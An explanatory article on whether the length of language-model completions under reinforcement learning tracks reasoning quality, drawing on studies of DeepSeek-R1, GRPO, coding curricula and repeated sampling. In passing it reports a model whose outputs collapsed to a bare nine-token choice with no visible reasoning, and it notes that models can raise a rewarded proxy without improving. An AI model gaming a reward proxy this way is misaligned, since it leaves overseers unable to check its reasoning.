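# Completion length as a proxy for reasoning quality in language models trained by reinforcement learning

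## What is completion length, and why is it read as a sign of reasoning?

Completion length is the number of tokens a language model generates in reply to one prompt. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit or a punctuation mark. Three English words come to roughly four tokens. Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training process adjusts the model based on the scores. During this training, answers get longer or shorter, sometimes by a large factor. Some researchers take growing length as a sign that the model has begun to reason more deeply. Others think a model that reasons well should need fewer words, so they expect length to fall.

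### What the number counts

A reasoning model's completion usually has two parts. The model first writes a thinking trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, where it tries out steps, checks them and sometimes starts again. It then writes a final solution, which a user or an automatic grader looks at. "Thinking" here is only a label for the text in the trace. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) also refer to a model's "thoughts", but say they do not assume these are like human thoughts.

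Completion length normally includes both the trace and the answer. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025), for instance, splits every output into these two parts for grading, but counts the tokens of the whole. Which part makes up most of the total depends on the task. If the answer is a single integer, nearly all the tokens are in the trace. A model that writes a program with no separate trace spends nearly all its tokens on the answer, so a falling length curve means shorter code, not shorter deliberation.

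Some of a response's length can even come from tokens after the answer. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, compares two output formats. Under the looser one, length grew quickly while the reward stayed flat. The stricter one required the response to stop right after the answer, which prevented that growth. The researchers attributed the extra length to "trailing garbage".

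A training run's "mean" completion length can also refer to either the average over all training steps or the average for the final model. In an ordinary run on logic puzzles, Yuan and colleagues found an average of 1,477 tokens over all steps, but 2,632 for the final model.

### Where the length curve comes from

The usual training method in this debate is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods used a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The newer method replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the function compares the model's answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against unit tests.

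The checks still have to become adjustments to the model, and a common way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of answers. The checker gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares that reward with the group's average to obtain the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

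Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes predicting which questions the model can solve only some of the time, and training on those.

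No term in this procedure refers to length. Length still changes during training because an update that makes a correct answer more probable also favours similar answers, including those of similar length, and some versions of the loss formula add a length bias. Length also matters through the token limit, since training software cuts off any answer that exceeds it. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduces a GRPO variant, warns that the standard penalty for these truncated answers can punish sound reasoning just because it is long.

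Developers record length mostly for practical reasons. Generating answers is often the slowest part of training, and long answers take more time and memory. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source training tool, lists mean completion length and the share of truncated completions among the metrics it logs, alongside mean reward. Anyone watching a run can therefore see length and reward curves without extra work, well before running any compute-heavy benchmark.

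### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the model that made rising length look like emerging reasoning. DeepSeek started from a base model, one trained to continue text, and applied GRPO directly, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the prescribed markers.

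*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a consensus over several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average response grew steadily longer over the same period. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. In one trace, an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back over its steps. The reward did not specify any of these behaviors. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the longer "thinking time" as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

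DeepSeek's own training details make that last claim too strong. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536, which made both length and accuracy jump. The jump is decent evidence that some of the extra length was useful, either because the model solved more problems with longer traces or because answers that had previously hit the limit could now finish. But it also means that engineers caused the jump by changing a setting. The word "wait" became frequent only after about step 8,000, so its rise is hard to separate from the change of limit. The two well-known plots also cover different problems, with lengths taken from the training questions and accuracies from AIME.

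Later experiments weaken the inference further. *Ring-Zero* tracked simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt and found that the answers to these also kept growing, a pattern it calls "length inertia". The added tokens were not turning wrong answers into right ones. GRPO also does not always increase length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO drove the average response length towards zero, as the model learned to give terse answers with no reasoning trace. Growth like R1-Zero's therefore depends on the task and the set-up.

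### The case for short answers

A long completion can also be read the opposite way, as a sign of poor reasoning. A student who does not see how a proof goes may fill two pages when five lines would do. *TAROT* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument for models that write programs, holding that a shorter program is more likely to contain just the essential steps, while a long output often reflects uncertainty or an inefficient search.

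Even people who value long traces lend some support to the suspicion of long answers. DeepSeek's researchers concede that R1, the successor to R1-Zero, reasons excessively on some simple questions, a fault known as overthinking. Marjanović and colleagues examined R1's traces and found a "sweet spot" for each mathematics problem, a range of lengths beyond which accuracy drops substantially. They also found that in many of the long traces the model keeps returning to formulations of the problem it has already considered, which they call rumination. *DAPO* reports that very long samples often contain gibberish and repeated words.

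### What "reasoning quality" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "reasoning quality", which can mean at least three things about a completion. One is that the final answer is correct. Another is that the steps are sound, meaning that each follows from what came before and together they justify the answer. A third is that no steps are wasted.

An output can be correct, soundly reasoned or economical without being all three. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, with no sound steps behind it. A trace may be sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line, or it may reach the correct answer soundly and then verify it six times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which a model had to pick the better of two research ideas. Late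 in training, its outputs grew much longer and its reward fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the required format and state a choice, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model was again choosing about as well as before, and with almost no excess length, but its outputs no longer contained visible steps that anyone could judge for soundness.

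Verifiable rewards check the answer, so most of the evidence about length concerns correctness, even where the claims are about reasoning. Yuan and colleagues explicitly define success as correctness and treat brevity as a preference among correct answers. That order seems sensible, but it makes length at best indirect evidence of correctness, the property that matters most.

### What a proxy has to do

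A proxy is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Completion length is useful as a proxy only if it tracks reasoning quality, at least in the data where the link is first noticed. Researchers often measure this with the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 (the points lie exactly on a falling straight line) through 0 (no straight-line trend) to +1 (the points lie exactly on a rising straight line). The coefficient can miss a curved relation. For example, if accuracy rises with length and then falls, r may be near zero. It also doesn't show which quantity, if either, causes the other.

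The link also has to hold for other models and tasks, and the early evidence is mixed. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts each model's answers to a standard set of mathematics problems into ten bands by length. For DeepSeek-R1, accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth bands and drops to 44.4% in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, accuracy in the longest band is still 84.4%, a few points below its peak. Distrusting the longest answers would therefore help users of DeepSeek-R1 but make little difference to users of Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

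Finally, a proxy may have to remain reliable when developers reward it directly, because the model can then raise the proxy without improving what it stood for. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded short answers from the start of training on logic puzzles, the outputs shrank to a fraction of their length and accuracy became unstable or fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) documents other side effects of applying length rewards directly, including inflated answers and text that repeats in cycles. This requirement matters less to someone who only monitors length and never trains on it.

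### Four comparisons

The claim that longer answers are worse is incomplete unless we know which answers are being compared. Researchers make four different comparisons, and a result from one does not carry over to the others.

Comparing many answers by a single model to a single problem holds the model and the difficulty fixed. *Re²* (2026) samples 128 responses to each problem and examines how length relates to accuracy among them. This method works only for problems that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, which are also the problems GRPO can learn from. *To Think or Not to Think* finds that length affects accuracy mainly on these problems. Even here, the direction of causation is unclear, since a trace may be long because the model made a mistake early on.

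DeepSeek-R1 uses fewer tokens on a simple sum than on an olympiad problem. Models also make more errors on hard problems, so length and error will go together across a mixed set even if longer thinking helps on every problem in it. Suppose a model answers an easy problem 100 times and gets 90 right, with the right answers averaging 600 tokens and the wrong ones 400. It then answers a hard problem 100 times and gets 20 right, with the right answers averaging 5,000 tokens and the wrong ones 4,000. Across all 200 answers, the right ones average 1,400 tokens and the wrong ones 3,600. The pooled correlation would make long answers look like a bad sign, even though the right answers to each problem are longer on average than the wrong ones.

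A third approach follows one model through training, or compares several runs that start from the same model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's curve is one example. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) does this more carefully by tracking a fixed set of problems that the model solved every time at the start, and finds that its answers to them still grew longer. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models whose training set-ups differ only in how strongly they restrain length, and finds that accuracy neither rises nor falls steadily as answers get longer. This approach is the relevant one for anyone hoping to use length as an early indicator of capability, because they are usually deciding whether to continue or stop a run.

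Finally, one can compare different models. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) tests how well models understand the layout and use of objects in images. In its tests, the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL writes shorter reasoning than the 8-billion-parameter version and is more accurate. The larger model may be brief because it is capable, in which case shortening the smaller model's answers would not make them more accurate. Park and colleagues also draw on models of different sizes when they associate short programs with ability, whereas DeepSeek tracked a single model during training. Both observations can be true, because a model's answers can lengthen throughout training and still end up shorter than a weaker model's.

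## Do stronger models write shorter solutions?

Park and colleagues trained nine models to write Python programs and found that the more capable ones wrote shorter solutions. They proposed conciseness as a "practical secondary proxy" for advanced reasoning. The pattern in their data is probably real, but it is much less clear that it has anything to do with reasoning, because the nine models already differed greatly in ability before this training.

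### The training runs behind the claim

All nine models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow requests. Six are from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which has a general version called Instruct and a programming version called Coder, each with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The others are Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Park and colleagues trained each model with GRPO in a single pass through about 15,000 Python interview problems. The model wrote eight answers per problem, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

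The experiment was not designed to study length. Its subject was the order in which a model should meet easy and hard tests. For each problem, OpenAI's models wrote tests in four tiers, called basic, intermediate, complex and edge, and the researchers kept the problem only if a known correct solution passed all of them. The reward adds up the model's success on each tier:

reward = sum over tiers of (tier's share of training × tier's weight × fraction of the tier's tests passed)

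The researchers tried seven curricula, each defined by its shares and weights for the test tiers. Three began with basic tests and added the harder tiers in stages. Of these, one weighted the tiers equally, one gave more weight to the two easier tiers, and one gave more weight to the two harder ones. A fourth curriculum ran in roughly the opposite order, starting with complex tests. The other three used only basic, only complex or only edge tests throughout. After training, the researchers scored the models on seven programming benchmarks.

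As training went on, the more capable models tended to write shorter solutions, and this tendency was more pronounced in the stronger ones. Mean completion length correlated negatively with benchmark scores, and more strongly than final training reward, which correlated only weakly. Park and colleagues conclude that length is the more informative early indicator of how a model will score. However, their correlations mainly relate length to scores at the end of training, which doesn't establish that length early in a run can forecast later scores.

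A figure in the paper shows the two correlation coefficients, but neither the caption nor the text identifies the runs used to calculate them. With nine models and seven curricula, the calculation could cover up to 63 runs, or only the best run for each model. The paper argues that more capable models write shorter solutions, which suggests that the calculation pooled different models.

### A low bar and a short cap

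Completion length predicts benchmark scores better than reward does, but the comparison favors length because each curriculum rewards different tests. A model can earn nearly the full reward by passing easy tests under the basic-only curriculum, but has to handle cases such as empty inputs and very large numbers under the edge-only curriculum. Pooling final rewards from the two runs would therefore weaken their correlation with benchmark scores, even if reward tracked ability perfectly within each curriculum. Length doesn't have this problem because it is measured the same way under every curriculum. Park and colleagues observe that stronger models reach higher rewards under the same curriculum, which fits this explanation.

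These completions are also very different from those that started the debate about length. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had at least eight times as much room per answer and spent most of its tokens on a thinking trace, while these completions consisted largely of the program itself. A shorter completion might reflect a better algorithm, but it might also just have fewer comments or lack a paragraph explaining how to run the program. The researchers mention that rewards started low partly because the models had not yet learned a strict output format, which they then learned quickly. A model that learns to write a program in the required format and then stop will probably write less, whether or not its reasoning improves.

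The token cap can also distort the mean. Suppose a weak model usually writes 300 tokens, but one answer in ten runs on until it hits the cap at 4,096. Its mean length is then about 680 tokens, more than twice its usual length. Nearly all the answers that hit the cap will fail their tests. In that case, a negative correlation between mean length and score would mostly reflect how often each model fails to stop. Reporting the median length, or the share of answers that hit the cap, would separate this effect from real differences in how concisely the models solve problems.

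### How much the starting model explains

The bigger problem is that the starting model influences both length and score. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model scored between 55.5% and 61.0% across the seven curricula, the 3-billion version between 66.5% and 71.3%, and the 7-billion version between 78.1% and 84.2%. No curriculum moved any of the three models more than five points from its score before training, whereas the average gap between the smallest and the largest was about 23 points.

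Across these 21 runs, about 96% of the variance in HumanEval scores (their average squared distance from the mean) lies between the three model sizes, and only about 4% lies between curricula within a size. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily with size will therefore correlate strongly with the score. Parameter count, which is known before training starts, has a correlation of about +0.96 with HumanEval scores across the same runs. Within this family, it would be hard to tell whether a strong correlation between length and score reflected anything more than model size.

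Size does not fully explain performance across model families. On HumanEval, all three 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 runs that Park and colleagues list scored below every run of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model. Length might predict such results better than size if Gemma's solutions were also longer, but a simpler method is to test the starting model once before training. Park and colleagues stress that a model's "effective capability", which they define as how well it follows instructions and writes code before training, matters more than its parameter count. If capable models already write concise programs at that point, then conciseness is a by-product of existing ability and is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

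### How pooling can reverse a correlation

Pooling models can mislead just as pooling easy and hard problems can. In an invented example, a researcher trains two models, A and B, three times each with different settings:

| Run | Mean length (tokens) | Benchmark score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, first run | 600 | 58 |
| A, second run | 500 | 57 |
| A, third run | 400 | 56 |
| B, first run | 300 | 84 |
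| B, second run | 250 | 83 |
| B, third run | 200 | 82 |

Within each model, the longer runs score higher, and the correlation is exactly +1. Now put all six runs together. The mean length is 375 tokens and the mean score is 70%. Pearson's r multiplies each run's distance from the mean length by its distance from the mean score, adds up the products, and divides by a scaling term:

r = −9,450 / √(118,750 × 1,018) ≈ −0.86

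The sum of −9,450 has two parts. The gap between the models contributes −9,750, because B writes much shorter solutions and performs much better than A. Differences within the models contribute only +300. Someone who saw only the sum would conclude that shorter solutions are better, which would be the wrong advice for either model. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

A standard remedy is to subtract each model's own average length and average score from its runs, then correlate what is left. In the example, this gives r ≈ +0.95, so the sign flips. Park and colleagues do not report such a calculation. Their results may well still hold, because the curricula that produced shorter programs may also have produced better ones within each model. But the pooled correlation can't show that, and neither can the length curves, where the clearest contrast is between strong and weak models.

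Seven runs per model would also probably be too few for a firm answer. With seven points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The scores are also noisy. One HumanEval task is worth 0.6 percentage points, so the 1.5-billion Instruct model's highest and lowest scores across seven curricula differ by only nine tasks. Centring the runs within each model and then pooling them would help, because it would provide several dozen runs for estimating the within-model relation.

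### Which benchmark defines "stronger"?

"Stronger" also depends on the benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shows this best, because all its runs start from the same model. These are its scores before training and under three of the seven curricula:

| Curriculum | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeForces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.0% | 52.6% | 33.6% | 32.0% |
| Weight on easier tests | 89.6% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 33.8% |
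| Weight on harder tests | 91.5% | 55.2% | 31.8% | 31.5% |
| Harder tests first | 89.6% | 36.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% |

MBPP is a set of basic Python tasks, while CodeForces and LiveCodeBench use harder competition problems. Training with a curriculum that put more weight on easier tests let the model solve one more HumanEval task but cut its MBPP score nearly in half. It also produced the highest LiveCodeBench score of all seven models. Putting more weight on harder tests gave the best results on HumanEval and MBPP but lowered both competition scores. Each run has only one mean completion length during training, so it can't track all four scores when they move in different directions.

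Which model is stronger also depends on the benchmark. Before the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model scored 75.6% on MBPP, 23 percentage points above Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On CodeForces it scored 10.9%, about a third of the Qwen3 model's score. If one of the two wrote shorter programs on both benchmarks, the shorter programs would come from the stronger model on one and the weaker model on the other.

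Park and colleagues found further evidence for this when they raised the token limit in tests of their trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On MBPP, the best results often came at 8,192 or 16,384 tokens rather than 4,096. A higher limit only affects answers that would otherwise have hit the lower one, so some correct answers must have been longer than 4,096 tokens, and a judge who distrusted long answers would have rejected them. On HumanEval, accuracy generally fell as the limit rose, and the researchers suspect that the extra room encourages verbose, error-prone code. That explanation is doubtful, because a limit that only stops generation doesn't affect the text before it. Chance variation between test runs, or the way the grader extracts a program from a cut-off answer, could explain the fall instead.

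### Same length, better answers: o1-mini and o3-mini

Comparing finished models on the same test avoids some of these difficulties. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems to OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini and its successor, o3-mini, and counted the reasoning tokens. They ran o3-mini at medium and high effort, settings that adjust how much the model reasons before it answers. A separate model graded the answers against reference solutions.

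At medium effort, o3-mini was clearly more accurate than o1-mini, but the two had almost identical distributions of reasoning tokens on the problems each answered correctly. The length of their correct solutions would therefore have given almost no indication of which model was better.

By contrast, raising o3-mini's effort setting from medium to high made its answers longer and slightly more accurate. The number of reasoning tokens at least doubled, exceeding 50,000 on some problems, while accuracy rose by about 4% on average. The extra tokens went to every kind of problem, including those that o3-mini could already solve at medium effort.

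Ballon and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on problems where the models reasoned for longer. They used a logistic regression, a statistical model of the chance of a correct answer, to adjust for the problem's subject and for four tiers of difficulty. Each additional 1,000 tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16% for o1-mini, 1.96% for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81% for o3-mini at high effort. The researchers attribute the smaller drop at high effort mainly to longer answers rather than more efficient reasoning. If every answer doubled in length with no gain in efficiency, 1,000 tokens would make up half as large a share of it, and the drop per 1,000 tokens would halve from 1.96% to 0.98%, which is close to the actual 0.81%.

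Four tiers are a coarse measure of difficulty for several thousand problems, so differences in difficulty within a tier may still account for much of the decline. The researchers acknowledge that the models may simply reason for longer on problems they can't solve.

The difference between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort is easier to interpret. Their token counts are similar, so stretching can't explain why their slopes differ. o3-mini remained reliable further into long answers. The researchers conclude that a cap on reasoning is more useful for a weak model than for a strong one, since the strong one still gets many of its longest answers right.

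### The leading models of late 2026

Stronger models are not reliably more concise. The best current model is among the wordiest, although another leading model is among the most concise. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with a score of 65 at its maximum effort setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, it generated 275 million output tokens on the index, nearly four times the median of 72.8 million for comparable models. Of the 73 models the firm ranks by verbosity, only one was wordier.

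OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, used only 54.3 million output tokens to score 57, also far above the median, in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Claude Fable 5.2 used about five times as many tokens to score eight points higher. Earlier, in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a separate index of coding agents while using fewer tokens than any other agent, which made it cheaper to run than Fable 5.1.

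The firm also plots scores against output tokens and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models held most of this frontier when the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model from another company on it. Its place there doesn't show that it uses few tokens, because the model with the highest score is always on the frontier, however many tokens it uses. OpenAI's models made up the rest of the frontier, which suggests that they need relatively few tokens for a given score.

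Developers seem to differ in how much extra output they will accept for a further gain in performance. That would explain why a larger model can write shorter solutions than a smaller one from the same family, as with the two Qwen3-VL models that interpret images, while the pattern does not hold across companies.

### Why token counts are hard to compare

Part of the difference in token count between models comes from the tokenizer, the program each developer chooses to split text into tokens. If one tokenizer averages four characters per token and another averages three, a trace of 12,000 characters counts as 3,000 tokens with the first and 4,000 with the second. Qwen and Gemma models use different tokenizers, so a training study that pools their token counts mixes two units.

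Tokenizers are unlikely to explain every gap, though. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025) tests reasoning models on problems of increasing size and reports that DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens than o3-mini at every size. Token use rose roughly linearly with problem size for both models, with very similar slopes. A tokenizer that produced a third more tokens for the same text would also have made R1's line a third steeper. The similar slopes fit better with R1 writing a fixed amount of extra text regardless of problem size.

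People comparing models often can't read the models' reasoning. OpenAI supplied token counts for o1-mini and o3-mini but hid their full thinking traces, so Ballon and colleagues could measure how much the models reasoned but not check whether a long trace explored several approaches or repeated one. Even with visible traces, token counts would be hard to interpret for many tasks in current indexes, in which a model works as an agent that runs commands, reads the results and tries again. Its output tokens add up over many turns and include commands and file drafts as well as reasoning, so an agent that tests its program before submitting it will look wordier than one that doesn't.

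Token totals also depend on the choice of tests. The general part of the index includes a set of 1,000 questions with a weight of 10% and a set of 70 scientific research tasks with a weight of 15%. A simple total ignores these weights, so a model that is wordy on the 1,000 questions can look wordy overall even if those questions count for less of its score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* therefore also gives a weighted average of output tokens per task. Between an older version of the index and the newer one, GPT-6 Astra's total at the same maximum setting fell from 60 million output tokens to 54.3 million, while its score rose from 53 to 57.

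Effort settings make the comparison harder still, because one model can have several typical lengths. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (2026) lists several ways to change how much a model writes before it answers: an effort setting, a prompt that asks for concise reasoning, training that favours short traces, and methods that steer the model as it generates text. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings. On the older index, Artificial Analysis found that their cost per task differed by up to a factor of four, with the low setting cheapest at $0.82. If the price per token is the same for all five, most of that difference must come from the number of tokens, though the cost covers text the model reads as well as text it writes.

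The headline score and token count for GPT-6 Astra come from the maximum setting, but Artificial Analysis lists medium as the default. Users who keep the default will therefore usually see shorter answers than the published count implies, and probably somewhat weaker ones. Testing whether a stronger model needs fewer tokens would require running each model at several settings and comparing how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy.

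## Are longer answers to the same question more often wrong?

When a reasoning model answers the same competition mathematics problem many times, its longest answers are usually its least accurate. This seems to conflict with good evidence that models write more on harder problems and often need the extra length to solve them. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that, for variants of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones on three sets of mathematics problems, and harder problems also got longer answers. Difficulty alone can make wrong answers longer on average, so the most useful evidence compares many answers to the same problem.

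### Why harder problems take more tokens

"Harder" can mean that a problem has more steps or that each step involves more possibilities. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) separated the two in *Critical Thinking* by describing ten reasoning tasks as finite automata, which are simple machines that read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed set of states. For example, a machine with two states (even and odd) can check whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s by reading its five characters and changing state at each 1. This problem has a run length of five and a state count of two.

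For each model and task, accuracy peaked at a certain number of tokens, which Lee and colleagues call the critical length. Across 11 models, critical length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length but only 0.23 with the number of states. Models therefore seem to need extra tokens mainly to keep track of more steps. The researchers then predicted the critical length for new problems and kept only answers close to it, which raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0%.

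Length also rises with difficulty on problems that a model always solves. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten answers per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. On the MATH benchmark, DeepScaleR averaged 1,691 tokens on questions that both models always got right and 2,833 on questions that only DeepScaleR always got right. All of these answers were correct, so failure can't explain the extra length.

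The pattern doesn't always hold on problems a model can't solve. DeepScaleR averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that neither model ever solved, but 6,646 on questions that it solved at least once and the other model never did. Su and colleagues call this underthinking, where the model either doesn't recognize how hard the problem is or lacks the knowledge to make further progress.

### Twenty answers to each question

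In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of answers to the same question. They drew 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models, then scored the answer with the shortest thinking trace, the one with the longest, and one picked at random. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions with 30 problems each.

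| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

In every row, the shortest answer did best and the longest did worst. The longest answers scored 12 to 19 points below random ones, while the shortest beat random ones by only 2 to 5 points in three of the four models. The 2-point gain for QwQ-32B amounts to two more problems solved out of 90. An unusually long answer is therefore a fairly strong warning sign, but an unusually short one is only slightly more reliable than a typical answer.

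Hassid and colleagues also split the problems into thirds according to how often each model solved them, and compared the length of correct and wrong answers. These are average thinking tokens, in thousands:

| Model | Easy: correct / wrong | Medium: correct / wrong | Hard: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B | 5.3 / 11.1 | 11.4 / 17.1 | 12.4 / 16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.9 / 13.7 | 10.9 / 17.3 | 14.4 / 15.8 |
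| QwQ-32B | 8.4 / none | 14.8 / 21.6 | 19.1 / 22.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.0 / none | 15.3 / 20.9 | 23.0 / 31.7 |

Correct answers get longer from left to right, but within each third they are shorter than wrong ones. A correct answer to a hard problem can be longer than a wrong answer to an easy one, as with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (14,400 tokens against 13,700). Discarding answers above 14,000 tokens would therefore reject many correct solutions to hard problems.

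The second table is weaker evidence than the first. Each third still mixes problems of different difficulty, and the correct answers in the hard third probably come mostly from its easier problems. The first table, which compares the shortest and longest answers, avoids this because every problem contributes one answer to each column.

The pattern was also less consistent outside mathematics. The researchers ran the same tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. In the hardest third, DeepSeek-R1's correct and wrong answers both averaged 17,900 tokens, and the other three models wrote slightly more when they were correct. Guessing may explain this, because a model that can't solve a question will sometimes pick the right one of the four options after a trace as long as those that end in a wrong guess.

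Hassid and colleagues used their finding to choose among answers. Their system starts several attempts at once, stops the rest when three have finished thinking, and takes the majority answer from those three. On the mathematics problems, this beat a majority vote over all the attempts and cut waiting time by up to 33%. The method works whether or not length itself causes the errors in long answers.

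### Answers can also be too short

Su and colleagues ranked ten answers to each question by length and found that, in most cases, accuracy rose slightly with length at first and then fell. DeepSeek-R1-Distill was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. DeepScaleR was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on GSM8K and its shortest on MATH.

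Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) report in *ThinkEdit* that three models DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs were well below their average accuracy on answers with fewer than about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Their detailed results are more mixed. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of traces were more accurate than average in all three models. On the hardest MATH problems, the shortest 5% were less accurate than average for the 8-billion-parameter model (78.6% against 85.5%) but far more accurate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (91.5% against 75.5%). These figures compare answers to different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain both the lower and the higher accuracy of short traces.

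Sun and colleagues' steering experiment is more informative, because it changes how long a model reasons about a fixed set of problems. They averaged a model's internal activations over traces longer than 1,000 tokens and over traces shorter than 100, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small multiple of this difference while the model writes lengthens its reasoning, and subtracting it shortens the reasoning.

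Steering towards shorter reasoning lowered accuracy in all three models. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10% and lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about the same amount. On hard MATH problems, it had no clear trend. The two sets of traces may differ in more than length, for example in how abstractly the model reasons, so the steering may change that too. Still, the experiment is good evidence that cutting reasoning short is not generally harmless.

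The researchers also edited about 2% of the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to remove their contribution to short reasoning. The 8-billion model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, while its average trace grew by only 3.6%. The edit mainly lengthened the shortest traces, so the change would barely have been visible in the average length that training software logs.

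### Why long answers fail

One possible cause is the token limit, since truncated answers usually count as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Truncation probably inflates some of Su and colleagues' figures. Their limit was about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000, so many must have hit it. The correlation between length and accuracy across MATH questions was −0.68 for DeepScaleR and −0.72 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. On GSM8K, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill's wrong answers averaged only 842 tokens, the correlation for that model was −0.16.

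Truncation can't be the whole explanation. Hassid and colleagues excluded answers where the model hadn't finished thinking, and the longest remaining answers were still the least accurate. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found a similar pattern across six mathematics benchmarks. Answers near the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but error rates also rose with length among answers that ended well before it.

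*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* doubled the output limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and models with very long average outputs still scored worse. Most answers that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one, so the lower limit was not cutting off many answers that were about to succeed. But answers that never finish count as wrong under either limit, so they may contribute to the lower scores.

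Extra reasoning may also cause errors, because a model that has found the right answer may go on to replace it with a wrong one. Su and colleagues suspect this, but their data can't show it because their ten answers are separate attempts, and the longest is not a continuation of a shorter, correct one.

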